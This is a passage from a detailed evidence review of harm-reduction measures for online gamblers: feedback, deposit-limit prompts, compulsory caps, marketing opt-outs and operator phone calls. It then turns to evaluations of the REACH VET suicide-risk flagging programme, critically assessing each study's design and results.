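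*The use of personalized behavioral feedback for online gamblers* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) has the same problem. It compared 1,015 volunteers for a feedback tool with 15,216 similar customers, and the volunteers gambled less over the next 14 days. The researchers matched the groups on age, gender and recent gambling but could not match them on whether they wanted to gamble less.

*Pilot Randomised Trial of a Brief Online Personalised Feedback Intervention* (Cunningham, Hodgins and colleagues, 2025) avoided these problems and found no effect. The trial recruited 1,586 British gamblers through a website that pays people to answer surveys. All had scored at least 3 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a questionnaire that took the place of automated detection. Half, chosen at random, received a report that compared their gambling with that of people of their age and gender, explained their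 risk and suggested safer levels. The other half only saw a list of what such a report might contain and rated how useful it would be.

The trial measured harm directly, with a ten-item checklist of common gambling harms.

| | Before | After 1 month | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harms reported, with feedback | 4.4 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Harms reported, without feedback | 4.2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Monthly loss, with feedback | £65 | £16 | £27 |
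| Monthly loss, without feedback | £58 | £16 | £34 |

Within a month, reported harms fell by a third and losses by three quarters in the feedback group, but the group without feedback improved just as much. None of the differences between the groups over time was statistically significant. A company that tracked only the customers who received feedback could have credited it with the whole improvement. Regression to the mean probably explains much of the improvement, because the trial only admitted people with high scores. The feedback was supposed to work partly by changing what participants believed about other people's gambling, but it didn't change those beliefs.

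Text messages may be worth a larger trial. In *Feasibility and acceptability of safer gambling interventions*, Arden-Close, Thomas and colleagues (2025) sent people at low to moderate risk six weekly messages that asked them to set goals or corrected their beliefs about other gamblers. Of the 167 participants, 95% were still in the study after six months. The study was designed to test whether a full trial was practical, not whether the messages worked.

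### Activity statements

An activity statement is a simple monthly summary of a customer's gambling. A site can send one to every customer, so it doesn't need to detect who is at risk. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British research organisation, tested four versions on more than 5,400 people who gambled on a simulated site. Collerton, Johnson and colleagues report in *Gambling Policy and Research Unit Synthesis report* that people who saw no statement went on to bet an average of £3.00 per round, while those who saw one bet between £2.79 and £2.95, depending on the version. These reductions of 2% to 7% were statistically significant for two of the four versions. People who saw a statement were also better at remembering how much they had bet, and 90% of participants wanted sites to introduce statements. Regulatory settlements funded the research, through the Gambling Commission.

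A simulation can show that people understand a statement and respond to it soon afterwards, but not whether a real customer would open it or whether the effect would last until payday. Someone who sees that they have lost £900 of their own money might also try to win it back, a reaction that is hard to reproduce in an experiment. Collerton and colleagues call reduced betting "an insufficient proxy for reduced harm" and recommend real-world trials. They have reason to be careful, because in a trial with a major UK bank, their messages got customers' attention but did not change their behaviour.

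### Prompts to set a deposit limit

A deposit limit stops a customer from paying more than a chosen amount into their account each day, week or month. The Behavioural Insights Team explains that people plan their gambling in a "cold" state, when they are thinking clearly, but may abandon the plan in a "hot" state during play. A limit is meant to hold them to the plan. Few customers set one without being asked, so sites prompt them.

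*Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity* tested deposit limit prompts on new customers of Paf, an operator based in Finland's Åland Islands. The site randomly assigned people to see a prompt while registering, just before their first deposit, just after it, or not at all. The researchers analyzed the 4,328 customers who mainly played slots, following each for 90 days. To keep Paf's finances confidential, they rescaled losses so that the median across all customers was 100.

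| Prompt | Set a limit | Share of these who later raised or removed it | Median net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 41% | 99.8 |
| At registration | 45.0% | 31% | 100.0 |
| Before first deposit | 38.8% | 29% | 100.0 |
| After first deposit | 21.9% | 39% | 99.8 |

The prompts increased the number of limits set sevenfold but did not reduce losses, even among the 10% of customers who gambled on the most days. Measuring success by the number of limits set would therefore have been misleading.

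Several things may explain this. The site showed the prompt only once, customers could choose any amount, and they could raise or remove the limit with seven days' notice. Many customers also had little gambling to reduce. A quarter never came back after their first day, and the median customer gambled on three days.

The trial could also have missed a modest effect. Its estimate for customers who lost money is compatible with losses from about 20% lower to 7% higher, assuming the researchers used natural logarithms. Across the three prompted groups, about 35% of customers set a limit, 29 percentage points more than without a prompt. If a limit reduced those extra customers' losses by a fifth, the average reduction across all prompted customers would be only about 6%, which is within that range. Paf funded the lead author's doctoral position, and the other two authors also had funding from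 state-linked gambling operators.

Heirene and Gainsbury, in *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, ran a larger trial with existing customers of four Australian betting sites. In October 2019, the sites sent randomly chosen customers a message about deposit limits, by email or in their account, and repeated it five days later to those who had not set one. The main analysis covered 26,560 regular bettors. Of those who got messages, 0.71% set a limit, compared with 0.08% of those who got none, a difference of about six customers per thousand. The wording of the messages made no clear difference. Customers opened only about 31% of the emails, and all the customers in the trial had already declined to set a limit earlier that year, when Australia made sites ask.

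Heirene and Gainsbury also report that customers who set limits went on to bet less. For example, among people whose average bet had been about A$46, those who set limits reduced it by A$29 more than those who did not. This result compares 153 people who chose to set a limit with 153 who didn't, so it has the same weakness as the studies of volunteers. It also held only for people who had been betting low to medium amounts, and there were too few heavy bettors to judge the effect on them. An Australian betting industry body partly funded the trial, and Gainsbury had received other industry funding.

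The Paf trial shows how misleading it can be to compare customers who set limits with those who don't. Among customers whom the site prompted before their first deposit, those who set a limit and kept it lost less than those who set none. Among customers who weren't prompted, those who set and kept a limit lost more than those without one. The limits worked the same way in both groups, but different people set them, since those who look for a limit unprompted may already know they have a problem. For the same reason, a customer who sets a limit unprompted, or raises one, may be worth flagging.

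In a field trial at a major UK operator, the Behavioural Insights Team found that simple changes to the limit-setting tool led customers to choose limits almost 50% lower. A lower limit protects someone only if they would otherwise have gone over it and don't then raise it. In the Paf trial, between 47% and 61% of customers who set a limit after being prompted reached it at least once.

### Reminders near a limit

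Norsk Tipping's customers must choose a monthly loss limit before they can play most of its online games. When a customer has lost 80% of that amount, a simple flag triggers a message from the company with a link to their remaining budget.

Auer and colleagues studied 54,002 customers with such limits. Between January and March 2017, 7,884 of them received at least one reminder. The researchers matched 4,692 of these recipients, or 60%, with customers of the same gender and similar age and gambling habits who had not received one. They then compared how much each group gambled from May to July.

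In 64% of cases, the recipient's theoretical loss had grown less, or fallen more, than the average for their matches. Auer and colleagues took this as evidence of an effect, because they expected 50% if the reminder did nothing. But they compared each recipient with the average of about 17 other people, and a few heavy gamblers can pull an average far above what most people spend. If nine people gamble £100 and a tenth gambles £1,000, the average is £190, and nine of the ten are below it. Recipients would therefore probably have done better than their matches' average in more than half of cases even if nobody had read the reminder.

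A comparison of averages doesn't have this flaw. Theoretical loss rose by 10% among recipients and 55% among their matches, so recipients increased their gambling by less. The reminder may still not explain the difference. If two people gamble the same amount and only one gets close to their limit, that person has probably set a lower limit. The lower limit would restrict their later gambling with or without a reminder, and people who choose low limits may be more cautious anyway. Auer and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate the two effects.

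The results for heavy gamblers are weaker still. In the tenth of matched recipients with the highest losses, 52% did better than their matches, which is no better than chance. PlayScan rated 23% of this group as high-risk, compared with 3% of all matched recipients. Most of the heaviest gamblers were missing from the analysis, because nearly all had received a reminder and so had no match. Auer and colleagues conclude that the study does not show how reminders affect high spenders, the people a detection system most needs to help. Norsk Tipping funded the research, and two of the three authors consulted for gambling companies.

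### Compulsory limits and breaks

A compulsory limit applies whether or not the customer cooperates. Since 2016, nobody has been able to lose more than 20,000 kroner (about €2,100) a month with Norsk Tipping, whatever personal limit they choose. Online casino games have a lower cap of 10,000 kroner a month and 4,000 a day. The company can enforce these limits across its shops, machines and website because customers need a player card, which links all their bets. When a customer lowers their personal limit, the change applies immediately, but an increase doesn't take effect until the next month.

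Such a cap almost certainly reduces the largest losses on the site, since the software refuses further bets. How many people it protects depends on the amount. Someone who reaches the Norwegian cap every month still loses about €25,000 a year, which would ruin many households.

A very high deposit cap affects few customers. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) examined two years of records from 47,000 customers of the betting site bwin. The site capped deposits at €1,000 a day and €5,000 a month, but 95% of customers never deposited more than €1,050 in a month. Only 160 people, or 0.3%, tried to exceed a limit, and their gambling was slightly worse afterwards. This is discouraging because regression to the mean should have made them look better, but without a control group the study can't show what they would have done without the cap.

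*Attitude Towards Deposit Limits and Relationship with Their Account-Based Data* cites a review by Delfabbro and King, who concluded from Norway's experience that compulsory limits might be the only effective kind. They also warned that high-risk gamblers might move to less regulated sites. Many heavy gamblers did go elsewhere when Sweden imposed a weekly deposit limit during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to *Effects of a National Preventive Intervention Against Potential COVID-19–Related Gambling Problems*.

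A forced break locks a customer out of a game or a whole account for minutes, days or longer so that the "hot" state can pass. Riley and colleagues reviewed 55 studies of harm-reduction tools, and only four were about forced breaks. They also describe a French team's randomised trial of a similar measure, a seven-day exclusion that at-risk online gamblers could not cut short. The exclusion reduced cravings and mistaken beliefs about gambling but had no short-term effect on how much people gambled.

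Longer breaks may reduce gambling more. Riley and colleagues describe a study that followed online poker players for a year after a self-exclusion ended. They spent less time and money than similar players who had not excluded themselves, except for heavy gamblers who had chosen a break of less than three months, whose spending did not fall relative to that of similar players. The players in this study had chosen to stop, so locking out unwilling customers may work less well. In Switzerland, where casinos must ban people they believe are gambling beyond their means, many banned gamblers crossed the border to play.

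### Measures that need no detection

A site can also stop sending marketing messages. Betting companies send customers emails, texts and app notifications, often with offers such as bonus bets. A randomised Australian experiment, *Direct gambling marketing, direct harm* (2026), tested the effect of stopping these messages. Its participants were 227 regular sports and race bettors willing in principle to opt out of marketing from every betting company they used. About half had at least a moderate risk of gambling problems. The researchers assigned 96 to opt out and provide proof, while the other 131 continued to receive marketing.

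Participants answered a short survey every 48 hours for two weeks. People who opted out placed 23% fewer bets, spent 39% less and reported 67% fewer short-term harms, all statistically significant differences. These effects are far larger than those found in any of the randomised trials of prompts or feedback, and the study measured harm as well as betting. Because participants reported their betting across all sites, the results should include any gambling they moved elsewhere.

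But the experiment was small and short, and the participants knew which group they were in. People who have just unsubscribed from every betting company may feel committed to gambling less, or may report gambling less because the researchers seem to expect it. Having to prove they had opted out may also have removed less motivated people from that group, which would make this a per-protocol comparison. The unequal group sizes are consistent with that. The experiment also didn't include people who would never agree to opt out.

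Other data from the same project are consistent with this. *Direct and affiliate wagering marketing and gambling-related harm* (Hing, Rockloff and colleagues, 2024) analysed 4,020 survey responses and found that people bet more, spent more and reported more harm when they had received more messages. This could partly be because companies send more messages to people who are betting more. Australian governments funded the project. Matthew Rockloff, who led the experiment, told the University of Bristol that it strengthened the case for tighter regulation and potentially a complete ban on direct marketing.

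The benefit of a detector is unclear for cheap, harmless measures like activity statements. The invented service from earlier has 1,000 at-risk people among its 10,000 users, and its software flags 600 of those 1,000. A message to everyone could reach all 1,000, while a message to flagged users could reach at most 600, so targeting would have to make the message about two thirds more effective per person to do as much good.

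Automated detection followed by a message might reduce harm, because people may take a message more seriously if it responds to something they have just done. Heirene and Gainsbury point to earlier British trials by the Behavioural Insights Team, in which the operator's risk system chose who got a message about deposit limits. Between 3.3% and 4.4% set a limit, compared with 0.71% in the Australian trial. However, the Australian customers had all turned down a limit before, so the gap may have little to do with targeting.

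Detection is more useful for measures that would be too severe for everyone, such as a low loss cap or a month's lockout. Companies could also use it to decide whom to stop sending offers to. They currently seem to do the opposite. Hing and colleagues found that bettors with moderate or severe gambling problems reported receiving more marketing than others. If the invented service stopped marketing only to users it flagged, the 400 at-risk people it missed would still get offers, whereas a ban on marketing to all users would protect them too.

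## Phone calls and letters to flagged gamblers

A gambling company can also have its staff phone or write to flagged customers. Calls take staff time, so the company has to choose whom to call. The best evidence comes from a Norwegian randomised trial with customers who had lost a lot of money. Over the following year, gambling fell by 30% among those who took a call and by 7% among similar customers who were not contacted. However, these figures exclude customers who did not answer the phone, and later studies of calls have weaker designs.

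### What happens in a call

The state-owned gambling companies Norsk Tipping in Norway and Svenska Spel in Sweden train their callers in motivational interviewing, a counselling style that draws out a person's own reasons for changing instead of telling them to change.

The caller first explains the reason for the call and asks whether the customer is willing to talk. At Norsk Tipping, the caller says that the company is contacting the customers who lost the most in the past year and that this customer is one of them, according to Jonsson in *New research*. Jonsson, a psychologist at Stockholm University, led the research on these calls.

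Next, the caller asks the customer to guess how much they have lost, and offers to tell them the true figure. Jonsson writes that customers guess between 20% and 60% of it, so someone who had lost 75,000 kroner (about €7,900) would guess between 15,000 and 45,000. He thinks people underestimate because they remember wins better than losses and lose the money gradually. In Science Norway's *Gamblers played and lost less after gaming company contacted them*, a Norsk Tipping adviser says some customers were shocked by the figure, but many were relieved to have had the conversation.

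The caller then discusses the figure without judging the customer, and might ask whether they plan to set aside another 75,000 kroner for gambling next year. According to Jonsson, almost everyone says no, and most of these customers are then willing to lower their loss limit. Some customers object to any suggestion that they have a problem. Svenska Spel's callers listen to these customers without arguing and encourage anything they say that points towards change, according to *Responsible gambling through a motivational telephone intervention to high-risk gamblers* (Håkansson, Franklin and colleagues, 2022).

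If the customer wants to cut down, the caller helps them do it during the call. At Svenska Spel, the customer can set or lower a limit, block future increases, or exclude themselves from the site. The caller can also tell them about a national scheme that bars people from nearly all licensed gambling. The call ends with a plan and a summary of what they have agreed.

In the Norwegian trial, calls lasted an average of six minutes, with a range of 1 to 45 minutes. Few customers decided to stop gambling altogether, and only about 1% wanted to know how to contact the national helpline.

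### The Norwegian randomised trial

Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues (2020), in *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling*, followed Norsk Tipping customers for a year after a call or letter. They randomly selected 3,009 people from the 10,000 customers who had lost the most in the previous 12 months, the top 0.5%. Their average loss in 2016 was 88,197 kroner (about €9,300).

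The researchers sorted these people into 1,003 triplets, groups of three people of the same sex with similar ages and losses. Within each triplet, they randomly assigned one person to a phone call, one to a letter and one to no contact. The letter included much of the same content as the call, including the customer's own spending, questions to reflect on and ways to cut down. Norsk Tipping made the calls and sent the letters between February and July 2017. The researchers then compared each group's theoretical loss over the next 52 weeks with the 12 weeks before.

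| | Call | Letter | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers assigned | 1,003 | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| Customers reached | 633 | 964 | |
| Customers in the per-protocol analysis | 596 | 596 | 596 |
| Fall in theoretical loss over 12 months, per protocol | 30% | 13% | 7% |
| Significantly better than no contact, intention-to-treat | Yes | Yes | |
| Rough estimate of the fall among everyone assigned | 22% | 13% | 7% |

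The effect of the calls hardly faded over the year. Jonsson's thesis, *Preventing problem gambling*, reports that in the first 12 weeks theoretical losses fell by 29% among gamblers who were called, 15% among those sent a letter and 3% in the control group.

The widely quoted 30%, 13% and 7% come from the per-protocol analysis, which included a triplet only if both the call and the letter got through. Dropping whole triplets kept the three groups similar in sex, age and past losses, but not in willingness to answer the phone. Everyone left in the call group had taken the call, while the other two groups still included people who would not have taken one, so the 30% may overstate the effect of calling.

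The intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by including all 1,003 triplets. Both calls and letters still did significantly better than no contact, which is the strongest evidence that they work. The paper's abstract gives no percentages for this analysis, so the last row of the table is a rough estimate. It assumes that the 370 people callers did not reach reduced their gambling by 7%, the same as the no-contact group. People assigned to a call would then have reduced their gambling by about 22% on average. That is 15 percentage points more than the no-contact group, compared with 23 points more for the people callers reached.

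The gap between calls and letters is also smaller in this estimate. Letters reach nearly everyone, so their figure stays at about 13%. The abstract reports that calls did significantly better than letters in the per-protocol analysis, but reports no such difference in the intention-to-treat analysis. A company that can't afford to call everyone it flags could reasonably send letters to the rest.

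The effect is moderate in money terms. Before the trial, these customers' theoretical loss averaged about 5,500 kroner every four weeks, and a 30% fall would still leave it at about 3,900 kroner (€410). More than 93% were still customers a year later. The trial did not measure debt, distress or any other harm, so it can't show how many of these people had been gambling more than they could afford, or whether they stopped doing so.

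The researchers also had no data on gambling elsewhere. *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020), a further analysis of the trial, puts Norsk Tipping's share of Norway's regulated market at almost 80%. The company's records cover both online and land-based play, so they would show a customer moving from its website to its shops, but not to a foreign site. Hans Jørgen Weihe, a professor of social work who was not involved in the research, warned in Science Norway that some people may hide their gambling by using other channels. He also said that gambling problems can return after a long time, so a year of follow-up may be too short.

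Part of the effect probably came from loss limits, which people in the call group were significantly more likely to lower during the following year. Norsk Tipping requires limits and delays increases, so a six-minute call can lead to a lasting restriction. The same call might have less effect at a company where customers have no limit or can remove it immediately.

The trial flagged customers by how much they had lost rather than by a risk model's score. Losses are easy to calculate and hard to dispute, but they don't show what a customer can afford. The trial therefore shows that calling the customers who lost the most reduces their gambling, but not that calling people with high risk scores would do the same.

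According to Jonsson and colleagues, Norsk Tipping had no say in the trial's design or in what they published, although its staff made the calls. Jonsson's post about the trial lists Stockholm University and a firm, Sustainable Interaction, among his affiliations.

### Which gamblers responded

Jonsson and colleagues also sorted the customers into six types by what they had played in the 12 weeks before the trial. Calls reduced gambling significantly more than letters among people who mainly played casino games and among a smaller group who mixed lotteries with other games. Among sports bettors and people who mainly used video lottery terminals, which are similar to slot machines, calls did better than letters in some periods but not over the whole year. The sixth type, who played bingo and casino games, had too few members to analyse.

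People who mainly played lotteries did about equally well with a call or a letter, so Jonsson and colleagues suggest that a letter may be enough for them. But this analysis left out customers who weren't contacted, so it's possible that neither the call nor the letter made any difference to lottery players. Callers rated only 26% of lottery players as ready to act at the end of the call, compared with 58% of casino players.

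*Reaching out to big losers* (Jonsson, Munck and colleagues, 2023) compared the 596 people who took a call with matched customers who weren't contacted. The calls had the largest effect on customers with the highest theoretical losses, and on casino and sports gamblers, men, and young and middle-aged people. The result for heavy gamblers is encouraging because Norsk Tipping's on-screen reminders had no clear effect on its heaviest gamblers. However, the researchers looked for these patterns after the trial, using only the per-protocol triplets. A new trial should test the patterns before any company uses them to decide whom not to call.

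### Studies without random assignment

Three later studies followed more customers or used flags closer to automated risk detection, but none assigned customers at random.

| | Sweden | Netherlands | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for contact | High losses or a worrying self-test | Signs of problem gambling found by software | High losses, a high risk rating or the customer's own request |
| Contact | 1,420 completed calls | 700 calls and 1,876 emails | 4,752 customers, 57% of whom completed a call |
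| Compared with | 1,504 people who did not answer | Similar customers whom nobody contacted | No control group |
| Follow-up | 4 weeks | 30 days | 12 weeks |

**Sweden.** Håkansson, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, studied calls that Svenska Spel made between September 2019 and April 2020. The company called customers who had lost more than about €9,000 in a year, or €900 in a month if they were under 25, and customers whose answers to an online self-test suggested a gambling problem. The comparison group was customers who had not answered after three attempts.

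Over the next four weeks, among people who completed a call, 10% set or lowered a limit, compared with 5% of those who did not answer. The figures for self-exclusion, which could last as little as a day, were 11% and 8%. Average theoretical loss fell by 25% among those who completed a call and by 19% among those who did not answer. Similar shares stopped gambling with Svenska Spel entirely (18% and 15%, a difference that was not statistically significant).

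People who answer calls from unknown numbers may differ from people who don't. Those who answered were slightly older, more often male and had been losing more, so their losses could fall further. Håkansson and colleagues adjusted for such differences when they analysed limits, self-exclusion and stopping, but not when they compared theoretical losses.

The analysis also left out 241 people who answered but did not want to talk, about one in seven of those who picked up. The comparison group presumably includes a similar share of people who would have refused, so leaving out the 241 makes the calls look more effective. Even if none of the 241 set a limit, 8% of those who talked or refused would still have set one, compared with 5% of those who didn't answer. But if none of the 241 excluded themselves, the gap in self-exclusion would shrink to 9% against 8%.

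The calls probably led more people to set limits, since callers helped them do so. It is less clear whether the calls reduced gambling. The most direct evidence of a problem came from a self-test. Among customers whose results suggested a problem, 21% stopped gambling after a call and 27% stopped without one. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't suggest that calls helped these customers stop.

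*Responsible Gambling Telephone Intervention to High-Risk Gamblers by a State-Owned Gambling Operator* (2020), a protocol by Håkansson and colleagues, describes a team of two or three callers who tried to contact as many gamblers with large losses as possible. The researchers argue that withholding calls at random from people who need support would raise ethical concerns. But if the team couldn't call everyone, choosing at random whom to call first would have created a fair comparison without reducing the number of people who got help.

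In a separate survey, Håkansson and colleagues asked customers about their gambling roughly ten days after a call. Of the 197 who took part, 40% had since gambled with another company, and 7% had used one that was new to them. Many had already gambled elsewhere before the call, so this doesn't show that the calls caused them to move. Only 13% said the call had annoyed or angered them, but Svenska Spel had invited 900 people, and those who disliked the call may have been less likely to reply.

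Every researcher on the Swedish studies except Håkansson worked for Svenska Spel, which also helped fund his professorship. Two of the researchers had been callers.

**The Netherlands.** *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator* (Auer and Griffiths, 2022) comes closer to testing automated detection. The Dutch national lottery used the tracking tool Mentor to help pick out customers who showed signs of problem gambling, then phoned or emailed them. Auer and Griffiths matched each of these 2,576 people with uncontacted customers of the same gender and a similar age who had bet and deposited similar amounts in the past 30 days.

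Auer and Griffiths found at least one match for 1,592 people. Of the matched people who got a call, 66% reduced their deposits by more, or increased them by less, than their matches. For emails, the figure was 62%. They took anything above 50% as a sign that the contact had worked.

This method compares each person with the average of about eight others, so a result above 50% is weak evidence of an effect. The earlier study of reminders near a loss limit, which Auer also worked on, has the same flaw.

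The software or the staff also had some reason to pick these customers over others who had bet similar amounts. If they picked people whose gambling had suddenly increased, while the matched customers had always gambled that much, the contacted customers would have been more likely to return to gambling less without any help.

Auer and Griffiths also excluded anyone whom the lottery had contacted more than once. Customers who kept gambling heavily after the first call were probably more likely to get a second, so this may have removed many of the failures and made the calls look more effective. But the lottery would probably have contacted customers whose gambling got much worse, so they could not serve as matches, which would make the calls look less effective.

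The study concludes that emails seem to be as effective as calls, but it can't establish this. The lottery tended to phone people who spent more. Matched customers who got a call had deposited an average of €8,265 in the previous month, compared with €5,036 for those who got an email. Those called did slightly better on all five measures of gambling, but none of the differences met the study's strict standard for statistical significance.

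Auer and Griffiths acknowledge that the results don't apply to the heaviest spenders. The lottery had contacted nearly all of these customers, leaving few similar ones for comparison. Auer worked for the vendor neccton, as he had during his earlier research.

**Norway.** A 2026 study by Jonsson and colleagues, which Kira Landauer reviewed in the research digest The WAGER, examined Norsk Tipping's calls between 2022 and 2024. Of 4,752 customers, 57% completed a call. Over the next 12 weeks, every measure of their gambling fell by a small to medium amount. Nearly 44% lowered their loss limit during the call, and their gambling fell more than that of customers who didn't.

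The study had no control group, so regression to the mean could explain much of the fall. The differences between types of customer fit this explanation. The largest falls were among new customers with high losses, people whose risk rating had recently risen, and people who had sought help through the company's Spillepuls programme. All of them may have been at a temporary peak. The falls were smallest among people with a long-standing high risk rating and people over 30 with high losses, whose gambling was probably steadier. Calls may also work better early, before heavy gambling becomes a habit, which would produce the same pattern.

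The control group from the 2017 trial isn't a suitable comparison. Its gambling fell by only 3% in the first 12 weeks, probably because the researchers had selected people by their losses over a whole year, which are fairly stable. People flagged for a recent change would probably show a larger fall even without a call.

Norsk Tipping's *Care calls* (2026), a summary of a conference talk, says that the company calls thousands of customers a year and that many take action during the call. The Paf trial of deposit limit prompts showed that such actions are a weak measure of success.

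### A trial with a risk flag

The trial most relevant to automated detection is under way at Norsk Rikstoto, which has a monopoly on horse betting in Norway. According to the University of Bergen's *Proactive phone calls to Norsk Rikstoto customers to reduce risky gambling*, the company's software checks betting records every day and flags high-risk customers. Customers aged 18 to 50 can enter the trial if the software has flagged them on at least five of the past 30 days and they have never received a proactive call from the company.

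Each week, the researchers randomly assign nine of 15 customers to a motivational call and six to a control group. They plan to include 195 people, with 117 in the call group and 78 in the control group. The main outcome is theoretical loss, which they will compare over days 1 to 90 and days 91 to 180. Both groups have the same flag, so regression to the mean should affect them equally.

The trial (NCT07028450) had not reported results by June 2026. The University of Bergen's listing, *Effects of Proactive Call to Customers of Norsk Rikstoto*, gives the start date as 16 February 2026, so no customer could have completed six months of follow-up before mid-August.

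The trial will still not measure harm directly, and it will miss any betting that customers move to Norsk Tipping or foreign sites. It is also small, with 117 people in one group and 78 in the other. A simple comparison of groups that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. In the Norsk Tipping trial, theoretical loss fell by 0.44 standard deviations among people who took a call and by 0.11 among people who weren't contacted, a difference of 0.33. Including people who don't answer would make the difference smaller. Adjusting for how much each person gambled beforehand would make an effect easier to detect, but the trial could still miss a benefit as large as the one at Norsk Tipping.

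## Suicide-risk models in health care

Studies in health care can measure harm more directly than most gambling studies, but suicide attempts and deaths are so rare that even very large studies can miss a real effect. REACH VET, the US veterans' programme, seems to have reduced recorded suicide attempts, but two evaluations found no effect on deaths. A randomised trial of inexpensive outreach to patients with suicidal thoughts found no benefit, and one of the two programmes it tested appears to have increased self-harm.

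### What a REACH VET flag leads to

REACH VET flags about 6,500 veterans a month, the 0.1% of patients at each site with the highest scores. Most of them have serious problems that their doctors already know about. Of the veterans flagged in October 2020, more than 90% had major depression or a substance use disorder, and almost half had experienced homelessness in the previous two years (Matarazzo, Eagan and colleagues, 2023, *The Veterans Health Administration REACH VET Program*). Even so, GAO found that the model flagged some veterans whom staff had not otherwise identified as high-risk. The lists are short enough for clinicians to consider each person. At the seven sites GAO studied, they ranged from 16 to 46 names in June 2021.

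Within two weeks of a flag, the clinician who works most closely with the veteran must contact them, assess the risk and discuss what care they need. The programme advises clinicians to tell veterans about the flag unless there is a reason not to. It also recommends measures such as a safety plan, which sets out how the person can cope in a crisis and whom to contact. It doesn't require any particular treatment, because there was little evidence about what helps people flagged by a statistical model. Flagged veterans may therefore receive quite different care, and an evaluation of the programme can only measure the average result.

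At first, clinicians reached only a minority of flagged veterans. In March 2017, they tried to contact 43% and got through to 32%. By December 2018, they were trying to contact 86% and getting through to 61%. Figures for September 2021 in McCarthy's talk on the programme, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, imply that clinicians were reaching about 88%. Matarazzo and colleagues write that 98% of veterans flagged in October 2020 received contact, but their measure counts attempts to make contact. Some coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to pursue veterans who didn't respond (*Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk*).

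### How the 2021 evaluation worked

McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, analysed the records of 173,313 people. They could not compare sites with and without the programme because the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had introduced it everywhere at about the same time. A recent suicide attempt raises a veteran's score, so regression to the mean would also have made a simple before-and-after comparison misleading.

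McCarthy and colleagues compared the share of flagged veterans with a recorded attempt in the six months before the flag and the six months after. They also ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, to see how much the highest-scoring veterans improved without it. Because care might have changed for everyone between the two periods, they also looked at veterans who scored just below the threshold, in the next 0.2% of patients. They estimated the programme's effect by subtracting the changes in these comparison groups, a method known as a triple difference.

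The table shows the calculation for recorded suicide attempts, in percentage points.

| Period | Change in top 0.1% | Change in next 0.2% | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15, before the programme | −7 | −3 | −4 |
| 2017–18, with the programme | −10 | −4 | −6 |
| Estimated effect | | | −2 |

In the first row, the share of top-scoring veterans with a recorded attempt fell by seven percentage points when nobody was acting on their scores, which shows how strong regression to the mean can be. In a before-and-after study, the full ten-point fall in the second row would have looked like an effect of the programme.

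The method assumes that, without REACH VET, the gap between the two groups would have changed after a flag in 2017–18 just as it did in 2014–15. Another new policy that mainly affected the highest-risk patients would break this assumption. McCarthy and colleagues found in earlier records that the groups were already following slightly different trends on most measures, including attempts. They describe the remaining differences as close to zero.

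### Fewer recorded attempts

After adjusting for age and sex, McCarthy and colleagues estimated that the programme reduced the share of flagged veterans with a recorded attempt by five percentage points (95% confidence interval three to six), which is the result people usually quote. The adjustment more than doubled the estimate, which is puzzling because the groups differed only slightly in age and sex. It also doubled the estimated effect on new safety plans. The adjusted figures may partly reflect how the statistical model converts its results into percentage points, so it is safer to treat the effect on attempts as between two and five points.

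In *Study Shows REACH VET Program Effective for Veterans at High Risk*, the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH) called the result a "5% reduction" in attempts, which understates it. If, for example, 15% of flagged veterans would otherwise have had a recorded attempt in the six months after the flag, a five-percentage-point reduction would prevent a third of those attempts, and a two-point reduction about an eighth.

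Preventing a third would be a remarkably large effect for a programme that reached between 32% and 61% of flagged veterans and required no particular treatment. The estimate covers everyone flagged, including those whom clinicians never reached, so the effect on those they did reach would have to be even larger. This is a reason to suspect that the true effect is nearer the lower figure, or that something else contributed.

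The data also include only the attempts that staff learn of and record. McCarthy and colleagues note that closer attention from clinicians could lead staff to detect more attempts, in which case the programme would have prevented more than the records show. They add that researchers need to better understand how sites learn of attempts. Most of the evaluators worked for VA, which runs the programme.

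The changes in care were modest. Flagged veterans completed about 30 more outpatient appointments per 100 people over six months and missed a slightly smaller share of their appointments. They also had about eight fewer psychiatric admissions and three fewer days with an emergency visit per 100 people. The number of outpatient mental health visits did not clearly change.

Among flagged veterans who had not had a safety plan in the previous two years, 17% got one within six months of being flagged, compared with 13% of similar veterans before the programme. The programme seems to have helped, but 83% still had no new plan, so there is a lot of room for improvement even without a better model.

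### No detected effect on deaths

McCarthy and colleagues had causes of death for about 152,500 of the people in the study. The table shows how many died by suicide within six months.

| Period | Top 0.1% | Next 0.2% |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–15, before the programme | 92 of 36,602 (0.25%) | 86 of 47,110 (0.18%) |
| 2017–18, with the programme | 84 of 30,288 (0.28%) | 60 of 38,515 (0.16%) |

The suicide rate rose slightly among flagged veterans and fell slightly in the comparison group, but these changes could easily be due to chance. After adjustment, the results are compatible with anything from 6 fewer to 19 more suicides per 10,000 flagged veterans.

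The study was too small to rule out a useful benefit. If the programme had prevented 10% of suicides among the 30,288 flagged veterans, about nine fewer people would have died. A suicide count of this size typically varies by about nine by chance alone, and the evaluation compares four such counts. A rough calculation from the table suggests that the study could reliably detect a fall in suicides only if it was almost half or more. McCarthy and colleagues estimate that detecting a 10% fall would take at least 430,598 observations, nearly three times as many as they had.

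*The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025), a later evaluation, also found no effect. It included 266,246 observations of veterans flagged up to June 2021 and compared the suicide rate with an estimate of what it would have been without the programme.

| Time since flag | Estimated change in suicide rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
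| 6 months | 18% higher | 17% lower to 69% higher |
| 12 months | 25% higher | 6% lower to 67% higher |
| 24 months | 8% lower | 32% lower to 24% higher |
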